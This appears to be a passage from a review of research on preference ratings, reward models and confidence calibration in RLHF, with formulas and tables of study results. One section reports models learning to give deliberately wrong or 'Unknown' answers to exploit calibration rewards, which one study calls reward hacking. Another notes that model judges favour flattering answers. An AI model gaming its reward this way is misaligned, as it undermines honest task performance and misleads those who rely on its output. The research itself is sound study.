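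These rates average 46%, while workers detected 58% of the planted flaws on average, so the rates seem to include explanations without a planted flaw. If so, a confident tone may have made workers less willing to report any error, without making them worse at telling real errors from imagined ones. Either way, when workers report fewer errors, they miss more real ones.

Tone had no clear effect on how much workers agreed with the verdict or trusted the system. Park and colleagues replicate the finding that assertive text draws fewer error reports, but not the finding that people rate it more highly. Moral verdicts about pictures are very different from news summaries, and readers may rely more on their own opinions when judging the verdicts.

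More confidence doesn't always make an answer more convincing. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 people in the United States to rate their belief in a claim from 0% to 100% before and after reading an AI's answer. Detailed answers with medium confidence changed beliefs most. Very confident answers also moved people towards the AI's position, but fewer people changed sides. After answers with low confidence, people were more likely to move away from the AI's position, often because they had misread it. This resembles the pattern in the 2023 quality scores, which caution lowered more than extra assertiveness raised.

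Preferences for definite answers also vary with the raters and the subject. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) used a neural network to find recurring differences between paired answers in seven preference datasets, and estimated how each difference affected the choice between answers of equal length. On Reddit, a definitive, unqualified answer won 8 percentage points more often. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial topics, answers that asserted definitive opinions won 8 points less often. In a third dataset, making a recommendation depend on the user's circumstances made no significant difference. The researchers had removed prompts with objectively correct answers, so these figures don't show how raters treat firm statements that are false.

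Raters can also favor an answer because it looks supported. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu et al., 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people who compared answers from two chatbots that could search the web. Users preferred answers with more citations. For 800 of the conversations, a language model checked whether each cited page supported the claim next to it. In a statistical model of users' preferences, the coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones. Irrelevant citations therefore predicted votes almost as well as supporting ones. The line about the atlas might help the false answer about Sydney in the same way.

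Voting data of this kind can't show whether presentation misleads people or helps them. Longer answers also won more votes in Search Arena, and some of them may have been more useful. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of about 137,000 votes from a French government-backed site for comparing models, describes an earlier attempt to adjust a vote-based ranking for style. The ranking changed, but the adjustment couldn't show whether style was a bias or a sign of quality.

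In *Substance over Style* (2025), users seemed to care more about substance than style. They ranked five AI coaching agents on both, and their overall preferences followed the substance rankings more closely. But the users judged the substance themselves. If people tend to see errors in answers they dislike, as the workers did with the misplaced outputs, they may also see substance in an agent that sounds competent.

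### How far the raters are to blame

In the 2023 experiment, the researchers served as the experts in the comparison, and they acknowledge that their ratings may be biased. They expected assertiveness to matter, and they could have noticed the tone of the text even if the instructions had been hidden from them. Their finding that workers miss many errors has other support. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) rechecked 500 summaries that earlier annotators had labelled factually consistent, using a language model to suggest possible errors, and found inconsistencies in 128 (26%).

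Workers also report errors that aren't there. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), the researchers checked a sample of 108 errors marked by workers and judged only 45.3% to be correct. If some reports in the 2023 experiment were also false alarms, workers caught even fewer of the real factual errors than their totals suggest.

Lack of time probably explains most of the missed errors better than carelessness does. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), only 24% of crowd workers passed a simple attention check on long texts, even with a bonus for passing. The workers in the 2023 experiments did far better on their check, which used misplaced outputs. Their instructions told them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, and they earned 60 pence for each pair of outputs they checked for errors. At the median rate of more than £13 an hour, this left less than three minutes to read two outputs and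 judge each for several types of error. Raters who can't look up every claim in that time have to decide which ones seem doubtful, and an assertive tone makes fewer claims seem doubtful.

### Proposed remedies

Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained and well-paid raters, combining several raters' judgements carefully, and measuring usefulness directly. Training probably changes the judgements. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared crowd workers' and experts' ratings of how empathic messages were. Their median agreement was only 0.33, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and the crowd workers gave consistently higher ratings. The study was about empathy rather than factual accuracy, though, and training alone doesn't give raters more time to look things up.

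Combining judgements can cause more errors to be missed when most raters miss the same ones. In the 2023 experiments, the researchers took the majority view of four workers and averaged ties. Suppose each worker independently notices 30% of the factual errors. Combining their judgements this way would catch only about 22%. If a single report were enough to send an output to an expert, the four workers would catch 76%, but they would also raise many false alarms. The large gap between workers and researchers is therefore partly due to how the researchers combined the workers' reports.

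Another option is to remove unreliable raters. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many ratings don't express a settled preference, and that researchers should check for this before combining the ratings. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This filtering can remove random answers, but it keeps raters who consistently trust an assertive tone too much. Letting raters say they are unsure would at least distinguish those who found no error from those who couldn't check.

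In the 2023 study, the workers who looked for errors also gave each output an overall score. For nearly every type of error, their scores tracked the reported errors more closely than the scores from workers who had judged quality alone. Asking raters to check the facts before they score an answer could therefore be a cheaper way to give factual errors more weight. It would help only with the errors they find, so they would also need enough time, or sources to check against.

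## Reward models and stated confidence

Reward models learn from judgements like those in the previous section, where workers reported fewer errors in assertive answers. If a reward model learns to favour assertive answers, RLHF will pass that preference on to the language model. Leng and colleagues looked for this preference in the confidence score, from 0 to 10, that a model writes under an answer when asked, because the preference is easy to isolate there.

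### Identical answers with different confidence scores

They used RewardBench, a public test set in which each prompt comes with a better answer, labelled "chosen", and a worse one, labelled "rejected". They added an instruction to rate one's own confidence and made two copies of an answer, one with a random low score (0 to 3) and one with a random high score (7 to 10). For instance, one copy of a rejected answer to "How do I detail a car?" recommends washing, polishing and vacuuming, then ends with "Confidence: 2". The two copies differ only in the score, so any difference in reward must come from it.

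Every reward model in the test tended to give higher rewards to answers with high confidence scores, whether the answer was chosen or rejected. This is reasonable for a chosen answer, but a rejected answer should get a lower reward when its stated confidence is high. The confidence score could also outweigh the quality of the answer. When the chosen answer had a low confidence score and the rejected one a high score, the reward models gave the rejected answer the higher reward far more often than they did without scores. A model trained with DPO, which can serve as a reward model because its probabilities imply a reward, showed the same preference for high confidence. The preference was weaker but still present without the instruction that explains the confidence scale.

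The test measures how often the copy with the high confidence score gets a higher reward, but not how much higher. If a reward model always gave that copy just 0.01 points more, the copy would win every comparison, but the gap would hardly affect training.

The source of the preference is also unclear. Leng and colleagues note that preference datasets generally contain no confidence scores, so raters can't have taught it directly. The reward models may have generalized from firm wording, or from text in which a low number accompanies poor work.

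### Stated confidence before and after RLHF

The next comparison used two pairs of public models from before and after preference training. One pair was Llama3-8B after SFT and after RLHF with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for the reinforcement learning step. The other was Tulu-2-7B before and after DPO. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the models' confidence scores were more spread out before preference training and mostly near the top of the scale after it. Five other datasets showed the same pattern.

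Higher confidence is a fault only if accuracy doesn't rise with it. To measure both, the researchers trained Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B themselves, using PPO on 20,480 prompts. They conclude that ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but their figures for Llama3-8B mostly show the opposite. Its expected calibration error (ECE) fell in nine of twelve comparisons, which covered six datasets, each with immediate answers and with step-by-step reasoning. With immediate answers, Mistral-7B's ECE rose on five of the six datasets, by at most 0.017.

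These figures are compatible with the rise in confidence. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On CommonsenseQA with immediate answers, Llama3-8B had an accuracy of 71.8% and an ECE of 0.208 before PPO, which suggests an average confidence of about 93%. After PPO, the figures were 76.4% and 0.173, which suggests about 94%. By this estimate, confidence rose in all twelve comparisons, by about one percentage point on average, but accuracy usually rose by more.

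None of the prompts in this run asked for a confidence score, so the reward model had no scores to reward. A second run tested the proposed cause more directly by keeping the same reward model and adding the confidence instruction to a quarter of the single-turn prompts. Afterwards, Llama3-8B got 10.5% of GSM8K word problems right when answering immediately. Its ECE was 0.895, which is what a model with that accuracy would get by giving every answer a confidence score of 10. Its AUC was 0.5, so its scores did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. This run is the best evidence that an ordinary reward model can push stated confidence to the top of the scale, at least when training prompts ask for a confidence score.

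### Two corrections

The first correction, PPO-M, retrains the reward model before PPO begins. The researchers took pairs of answers from twelve public datasets and attached a high and a low score to each answer. They then trained the reward model to prefer high confidence on the chosen answer $y_c$ and low confidence on the rejected answer $y_r$:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(y_c, \text{high}) - r(y_c, \text{low})\big) - \log\sigma\big(r(y_r, \text{low}) - r(y_r, \text{high})\big)$$

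This method requires no answer key, so it can be used for open-ended requests. But it relies on the label "chosen" as a proxy for quality, and the better of two answers can still be wrong. Where datasets included quality scores, the researchers kept only pairs whose scores clearly differed, partly because a chosen and a rejected solution to a mathematics problem may reach the same result.

The second correction, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output during PPO. It removes the confidence score from the reply, has the reward model score the answer alone, and compares the result $\hat r$ with a running average $\Delta$ of recent scores. With the stated confidence $s$ rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the final reward is

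$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \Delta)(s - 0.5)$$

With a running average of 2, the rewards for a below-average and an above-average answer are:

| Score of the answer alone | Reward at confidence 0.2 | Reward at confidence 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 3.8 |

High confidence now lowers the reward for a poor answer by 1.4 points and raises the reward for a good one by the same amount. But the formula doesn't reward an accurate report of uncertainty. Suppose a model expects its answer to score 3 with 60% probability and 1 otherwise. The expected score is 2.2, slightly above the running average, so the expected reward rises with $s$ and is highest at a stated confidence of 1, not 0.6. The payment scheme in the first section, which paid a forecaster the probability she had given to the outcome, rewarded exaggeration in the same way. PPO-M has a related gap, since its training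 examples contain no confidence scores from 4 to 6.

PPO-C also compares scores across prompts, although a reward model's training determines only the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt. If scores are generally high for some type of prompt, PPO-C will reward high confidence even in answers that are poor compared with other answers to the same prompt.

### What the corrections changed

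These are averages over the six datasets for Llama3-8B with immediate answers. The implied confidence is accuracy plus ECE.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Implied confidence | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 51.5% | 0.43 | 94% | 0.55 |
| Ordinary PPO | 54.1% | 0.41 | 95% | 0.55 |
| PPO with confidence prompts | 53.8% | 0.46 | 99.7% | 0.51 |
| PPO-M | 54.4% | 0.37 | 92% | 0.56 |
| PPO-C | 53.6% | 0.33 | 87% | 0.54 |

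Both corrections lowered the calibration error and changed accuracy by about half a point or less. For Mistral-7B, the average error fell from 0.40 with ordinary PPO to 0.33 with PPO-M and 0.35 with PPO-C. The largest single improvement was on CommonsenseQA, where PPO-C reduced Llama3-8B's error from 0.173 to 0.046.

However, the AUC barely changed. The corrections mostly made the model less confident in everything, without making its confidence a much better guide to which answers were right. On TruthfulQA, Llama3-8B strongly tended to write 10 after ordinary PPO and tended to write 9 after PPO-M. Replacing every 10 with a 9 would lower the ECE of a very overconfident model by 0.1, but it wouldn't help a reader tell which answers were right. Llama3-8B also remained very overconfident after PPO-C. When it answered GSM8K problems immediately, it got about nine in ten wrong and still stated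 a confidence of about 9.

A stronger PPO-C adjustment improved calibration but slightly reduced general quality. Raising its coefficient from 0.5 to 2 cut the calibration error on CommonsenseQA from 0.155 to 0.046, while the score on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10, fell from 8.03 to 7.87. Using PPO-M and PPO-C together worked no better than using either alone.

The DPO version did improve the ranking of answers. It adds the two PPO-M comparisons to the ordinary DPO loss. In a Mistral-7B model already trained with DPO, it lowered the average ECE over the six datasets from 0.40 to 0.26 and raised the AUC from 0.55 to 0.61 when the model answered immediately. Further training with ordinary DPO on the same pairs, without confidence scores, lowered the ECE to 0.32, so about half of the drop in ECE came from the extra data. This training also lowered the AUC slightly, to 0.54,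 so the better ranking came from the confidence comparisons.

### Length, lists, jargon and vagueness

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models overvalue five features of answers: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They count an answer as vague if it makes many general claims instead of a few specific ones. For example, a vague answer to a question about the benefits of exercise is that it "supports health, and enhances well-being", while a specific answer would mention visceral fat and the risk of diabetes.

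For each feature, the researchers took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to each one to contain more of that feature. GPT-4o then rewrote that version to remove the feature, so that both answers in a pair were rewrites and differed mainly in the feature. Three people compared the two answers to each question. The researchers ran the same comparisons on four reward models and on three general-purpose models acting as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

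Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than half the time, and by this measure they overvalue both a great deal. They also scored the wordier answer higher in 60.1% of pairs. They scored answers with lists higher in 89.5% of pairs, but people preferred lists too, and the models disagreed with them on only about 15% of pairs, so by the same measure they hardly overvalue lists.

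People chose sycophantic answers, which flattered the user, in about 50% of pairs. The reward models chose them about as often, but the general-purpose judges chose them in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs. The judges' preference for flattery is a concern for preference datasets rated by a language model.

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 pairs from Skywork, the preference dataset used to train all four reward models. When only one answer in a pair used list formatting, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. In the logistic formula for reward models, these rates correspond to score bonuses of about 0.64 and 0.18 points. The test counts only which answer scores higher, so even the smaller bonus would make a reward model choose the jargon version of two otherwise identical answers every time.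 A reward model can therefore show a near-uniform preference in the test even if it learned only the slight preference present in the data.

In the rewritten pairs, the presence of a feature correlated with the reward models' choices at 0.36 on average and with people's choices at −0.12, so people mildly disliked what the reward models favoured. This difference is only partly linked to the training data. List formatting had the larger tilt of the two features above, yet reward models agreed with people most on that feature. In natural answers the features also occur together with others, and jargon may be common in answers that are better for other reasons.

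Retraining gave more direct evidence. The researchers had GPT-4o add one of the features to rejected answers, then retrained the reward models to prefer the chosen answers, which lacked it. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy, because the reward models had not favored these features more than people did, and penalizing them overcorrected. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed. So training data can remove such a preference, although this doesn't prove that the original data created it.

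### A reward for correctness and confidence together

Reward models only estimate what people prefer. When a question has a known answer, a program can check the reply and training can reward the stated confidence directly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to state its confidence $q$, from 0 to 1, along with its answer. The reward is one point for a right answer minus the squared error of the confidence:

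$$R = a - (q - a)^2, \qquad a = 1 \text{ if the answer is right and } 0 \text{ if it is wrong}$$

The subtracted term is the Brier score, another strictly proper scoring rule. For example, a model might be right 60% of the time on some type of question. If it states a confidence of 0.6, its reward is 0.84 for each right answer and −0.36 for each wrong one, or 0.36 on average. If it states 1.0, its reward is 1 or −1, or 0.20 on average. A reward for correctness alone would average 0.60 in both cases, so it would give the model no incentive to state its confidence accurately.

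In general, if the chance of being right is $p$, the expected reward works out to

$$p^2 - (q - p)^2$$

The second term is zero only when the stated confidence equals the chance of being right. The first term grows with $p$, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. Damani and colleagues prove both properties and show that they also hold for other bounded proper scores.

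They trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B in two separate experiments. One used HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. To create real uncertainty, the researchers removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples. The other used mathematics problems. They then tested each model on the task it had trained on and on five or six others:

| Training | Accuracy, trained task | ECE, trained task | Accuracy, new tasks | ECE, new tasks |
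|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, tested on HotpotQA | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, combined reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| None, tested on mathematics | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics, correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics, combined reward | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

When the model was trained on correctness alone, its accuracy and ECE on HotpotQA added up to 100%, which indicates that it stated near-certainty in every answer. The combined reward removed almost all of this calibration error while lowering accuracy by less than one point. It also raised the AUC from 0.50 to 0.69 on HotpotQA and from 0.50 to 0.68 on the new tasks, so the stated confidence helped to identify mistakes, which it had hardly done under PPO-M and PPO-C.

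The gains carried over only partly to new tasks. An error of 0.21 or 0.25 is about half that of the model trained on correctness alone, but still large. Only one of several competing answers to a question can be right, so the confidences in them should add up to at most 100%. The totals stayed close to 100% on HotpotQA but often exceeded it on new tasks.

Most of the improvement came from the reward, not from the extra reasoning about uncertainty. Prompting the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the combined reward had an error of 0.09 even when prompted to skip the analysis, and its replies were less than half as long.

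A separate model that estimates whether an answer is right is a strong alternative to the combined reward. Its ECE was 0.07 on HotpotQA. On mathematics it matched the combined reward's ECE of 0.10 and ranked answers better, with an AUC of 0.78 against 0.67. However, its estimates were usually less accurate on new tasks, and it requires training and running a second large model. On mathematics, the researchers also tried a short round of SFT on written analyses of uncertainty before the reinforcement learning. This gave the lowest calibration errors of all, 0.08 on the trained task and 0.18 on new ones, but accuracy on new tasks fell to 43.8%, below the untrained model's. They suspect that SFT made the model forget some of what it knew.

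The combined reward has since become a starting point for other methods, including *RL-ARC* (2026).

### When a wrong answer pays

Without the point for correctness, the squared-error penalty would reward deliberately wrong answers. A model that is right 60% of the time and states a confidence of 0.6 would score −0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 would score 0.

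Adding a point for correctness doesn't always remove the incentive to give a wrong answer on purpose. If the log score replaces the squared error, a model with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07, which is less than the 0 it would get for a deliberately wrong answer stated with 0% confidence. An honest attempt has the higher expected reward only if its chance of success is above about 65%. If the reward instead subtracts twice the squared error, the threshold is 50%.

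Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, tested whether models learn to exploit such rewards. They compared more than a dozen rewards on models with a few billion parameters. With the squared error or the log score alone, Qwen2.5-3B ended with an accuracy of almost zero on all four datasets. On a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, the rewards that included a point for correctness gave these accuracies:

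| Reward | Break-even chance | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | None | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus squared error | None | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 50% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus log score | 65% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The rewards with a break-even point reduced accuracy, and the proportional loss was greatest on hard questions, where a model gains most by giving up. Some replies were just "Unknown", with a confidence of 0. Tan and colleagues call this reward hacking, but a reward that makes an attempt worthwhile only if it has more than a 50% chance of being correct also resembles a test that penalizes wrong answers at a threshold of 0.5. A developer might want that behaviour, as long as the model writes "Unknown" and doesn't invent an answer that it rates as likely to be wrong.

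The connection to such tests is exact for rewards without a break-even point. In the scheme that Kalai and colleagues proposed, a wrong answer at a threshold of $t$ costs $t/(1-t)$ points. One can treat a stated confidence of $c$ as agreeing to answer under every threshold below $c$. Adding up the results over all those thresholds, with a weight of $2(1-t)$ on each, gives Damani's reward:

$$\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,dt = 1 - (1-c)^2 \quad \text{if right}, \qquad -\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = -c^2 \quad \text{if wrong}$$

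Tan and colleagues prove that any non-negative weighting yields a reward under which a model never benefits from deliberate errors. The weights determine whether overconfidence or underconfidence is penalized more. In their experiments, rewards that penalized overconfidence lightly generally produced more overconfident models, and rewarding correctness alone produced the most overconfident ones.

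With Damani's reward, accuracy was usually within about one point of that from training on correctness alone. On DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, it was one to two points lower. But training can still fail when the reward creates a sound incentive. A hybrid of squared error and log score, which passes the same mathematical test as Damani's reward, lowered accuracy on the easier DeepMath problems from 53% to 33%. The main comparisons test models on the kinds of questions they trained on, so they add little to Damani's evidence about new tasks.

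### Rewards for saying "I don't know"

A simpler reward leaves out the confidence score and gives partial credit for abstaining. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores $c$, which is between 0 and 1, and a wrong answer scores 0, so answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above $c$. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that standard reinforcement learning often fails to teach models this rule. They trained a small network to find its way through a maze or retreat to a safe square. The network soon retreated every time when retreating scored 0.3 or more, and almost stopped retreating when it scored 0.1.

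Early in training the network rarely solves the maze, so retreating really is the better choice. By the time it retreats almost always, it makes too few attempts to discover that it could do better. Arora and colleagues show that the learning signal shrinks in proportion to the probability left on the other outcomes. They replaced the expected reward with an objective that uses logarithms:

$$(1-c)\,\log P(\text{right}) + c\,\log\big(1 - P(\text{wrong})\big)$$

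The first term falls without limit as the chance of a right answer approaches zero, which keeps up the pressure to attempt the task.

They used this objective to train language models on mathematics, with an instruction in each prompt about how cautious to be. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, training on correctness alone produced wrong answers 79.1% of the time. The most cautious setting ($c = 0.8$) cut this to 8.9%, but it also reduced right answers by 3.1 percentage points. Since at most 20.9% of answers were right with correctness-only training, this was a loss of at least about 15% of the right answers.

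Because of the logarithms, the new objective also still favors some guessing. Suppose $c$ is 0.8 and a model's attempts at a problem succeed 10% of the time ($p = 0.1$). The model maximizes its expected reward by never attempting the problem, but it maximizes the new objective by attempting it 22% of the time, or $(1-c)/(1-p)$. The AIME results fit this. At most two-thirds of the cautious model's answers were right, although the reward makes an attempt worthwhile only when the chance of success is above 80%.

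Arora and colleagues also compared their method with Damani's, treating Damani's model as abstaining when its stated confidence fell below a cutoff. On two small Qwen3 models, Arora's method gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Stated confidence is still more flexible, because each reader can apply their own cutoff to the same answer, whereas a model trained to abstain needs its acceptable level of risk set in advance.

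## Preference for predictable text

Besides lists and jargon, raters may favour whatever wording they expect. Zhang, Yu and colleagues make this argument in *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025). They claim that when two answers are equally correct, people tend to prefer the more typical one, meaning the one that a base model finds more likely. They call this typicality bias and present it as a cause of mode collapse, the loss of variety in a model's answers after training. (The mode of a distribution is its most likely outcome.)

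### Estimating the preference

HelpSteer is a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and for overall helpfulness. Zhang's team formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. For each answer they calculated $\bar\ell$, the average log probability per token under a base model. They then fitted the logistic formula used for reward models:

$$P(A \text{ rated more helpful}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(\bar\ell_A - \bar\ell_B)}}$$

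If typicality made no difference, $\alpha$ would be zero. The estimate was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 Base, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival was rated more helpful about 59% of the time. The paper's text gives the effect of one standard deviation as 17 to 19 percentage points, but its table shows that this is the change over two standard deviations, from about 41% to 59%. With all 28,283 pairs and an adjustment for correctness, $\alpha$ was lower, at 0.46 and 0.49.

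Equal correctness ratings don't guarantee equally correct answers, since raters miss many errors. The regression, as the paper describes it, also doesn't control for coherence or length. Incoherent text is unlikely and unhelpful, so some of $\alpha$ may reflect raters' sensible dislike of bad writing. Length could matter because the first few tokens of a text are the hardest to predict, which lowers the average likelihood per token of short answers. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, ran into this problem when a model's entire story was the word "Silence". Scored without its prompt, it looked about three times as surprising per token as an ordinary story. If raters find fuller answers more helpful, a preference for length could look like a preference for typicality.

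Zhang's team also checked 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets. The preferred answer was the more likely one 54% to 62% of the time, depending on the dataset and the base model. These pairs were not matched on correctness, and GPT-4 did the rating in one of the datasets, so they are weaker evidence about people's preferences.

### How a preference sharpens the probabilities

To work out what this preference does in training, Zhang's team split the reward into the answer's true usefulness, $u$, and a bonus for typicality:

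$$r(x, y) = u(x, y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

(They add a noise term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels.) The best model under RLHF, with a penalty of strength $\beta$, gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$. The typicality bonus contributes a factor of $e^{(\alpha/\beta)\log \pi_{\text{ref}}}$, which equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\alpha/\beta}$. The result is

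$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}\; e^{u(x, y)/\beta}$$

Among equally useful answers, training therefore raises the starting probabilities to the power $1 + \alpha/\beta$ and rescales them. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the earlier case of DPO on preferences that follow the starting model's own odds.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the starting model chooses between two equally good wordings, 60% to 40%. If a text contains ten independent choices of this kind, the chance of getting the more typical wording every time also changes:

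| $\beta$ | Exponent | More typical wording | More typical wording in all ten places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 65% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 69% | 2.5% |
| 0.1 | 6 | 92% | 43% |

In the last row, the model writes smooth, predictable text that is nearly the same each time. In one of the paper's examples, a model wrote three stories that began "Without a goodbye". In all three, a woman called Elara had vanished and her side of the bed was cold. Repeated answers also agree more often than their accuracy warrants (see the section on consistency).

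The formula is correct, but the estimates of $\alpha$ can't be plugged into it directly, because the regression used the average log probability per token and the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. For an answer of 100 tokens, a coefficient of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to 0.0057 on the total. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the exponent is 1.06, and a 60/40 choice becomes 61/39. The exponent would be 6.7 only for an answer one token long. So the HelpSteer result supports the direction of the effect, but for long answers it doesn't support the near-total collapse in the table's last row.

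Preference training can also narrow a model's answers without any typicality bias, since a weak penalty magnifies small leads in true usefulness too.

### Variety after SFT and after DPO

Zhang's team asked successive versions of a 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model to continue poems, then measured how varied the results were. Their score is 0% if all the poems have the same meaning and rises the more they differ. It roughly halved at each stage, from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. SFT doesn't use comparisons between answers, so raters' preferences between them can't explain the first drop.

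Nik Khah and Bahreini found a similar pattern in predictability. They had each version of two 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, write short stories, and measured each story's surprisal (how unpredictable its tokens were) under the other family's base model. Compared with stories written before SFT, OLMo-2's had 9.2% lower surprisal per token after SFT and 7.0% lower after DPO. For Zephyr, the drops were 24.9% and 24.0%. SFT produced the drop in both families, and DPO slightly reversed it. DPO did make the stories more predictable to each family's own final model, so it seems to have moved them towards a style specific to that family rather than towards text that is predictable to any model.

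*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites earlier work in which the largest drop in variety came during SFT for some models and during DPO for others. It also cites a study in which RLHF reduced variety in summaries but made no meaningful difference to variety in instruction following.

Whether SFT makes a model's output less varied depends on the examples. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) compared base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote stories that began "Once upon a time", and another model labelled features such as the location and the main character's name. The variety of the stories increased with model size for base models but decreased for instruct models. When the researchers ran SFT themselves,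 variety fell as they added examples and as the model fitted the examples more closely. They suggest that instruction data covers a narrower range of content than pretraining text, and that larger models reproduce this narrow range more closely.

Skobelev and colleagues found that more SFT data brought the variety of models' answers closer to that of people's. They measured variety by the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. They divided the model's collision probability by the one for people, so a ratio of 2 means that the model has half as many effective choices as people do. Four instruct models answered questions from three large social surveys as people from particular demographic groups. Three of the models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After SFT on about 3,000 real responses, all four were within 10% of the human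 level on every survey. The fourth model had started close to the human level, but after a little training its ratio on one survey rose to 2.22 before it came back down.

SFT can also reduce excess variety. On programming problems, two of the four models initially wrote more varied programs than people did, and two wrote less varied ones. Training on human solutions moved all four closer to the human level.

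These results are compatible with Springer's, because in both studies SFT moved the model's variety towards that of its examples. Log loss explains why. If $q$ is the distribution of the data, $p$ is the model's distribution and $C$ is the collision probability, Skobelev and colleagues prove that

$$|C(p) - C(q)| \;\leq\; \sqrt{D_{KL}(q \,\|\, p)}$$

A model whose log loss is within 0.01 of the minimum therefore has a collision probability within 0.1 of the data's. Preference training does not guarantee this. If raters favour typical text, collecting more comparisons only makes the reward model better at predicting that preference.

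### Predictability and model judges

Language models now supply many of the ratings used in preference training. If training also taught these models to favour predictable text when they rate answers, their ratings could make the next models' answers even more predictable.

Model judges tend to favour text to which they assign a high probability. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), judges preferred answers from models in their own family. They assigned the tokens in those answers an average probability of about 50%, compared with 25% for answers from other families. Adjusting for likelihood reduced the same-family preference by 61%, but the study does not establish whether likelihood causes the preference.

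Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether the preference for predictable text grows during training. They showed each version of OLMo-2 and Zephyr 200 pairs of stories written by the other family and measured its probability of choosing each story as the better one. After they adjusted for length, the preference for the more predictable story did not grow by as much as one percentage point in any trained version. These estimates are imprecise because the study used only ten story prompts. The true growth could be up to 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 for the pairs that differed most. The base version of OLMo-2 favoured the more predictable story by only about 2.6 points, so the data don't rule out that training doubled its preference.

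This result shows that a model's writing can become more predictable while its choices as a judge hardly change. It doesn't contradict typicality bias in people, because the study's main test had no human raters and the study didn't examine the reward models used in training. The two models were small, and the stories in each pair came from different training stages, so it was hard to separate a judge's response to predictability from its response to other effects of training.

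The wording of the question affected the judges more. Zephyr's SFT version chose a scrambled copy of a story over the original 87% of the time when asked which was more *creative*, but chose the original 88% of the time when asked which was *better*.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang's team proposes a prompting method called verbalized sampling as a remedy. The user asks for five jokes about coffee, each with its probability, instead of one joke. A model that always gives its most typical reply will then give a typical list, which contains different jokes. Across creative writing tasks, verbalized sampling increased variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over asking directly. In the poem test, it kept about two-thirds of the base model's variety after DPO, compared with 24% for direct prompting.

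It is less clear that the probabilities are needed. People rated the variety of pairs of outputs from 1 to 4:

| | One at a time | A list | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

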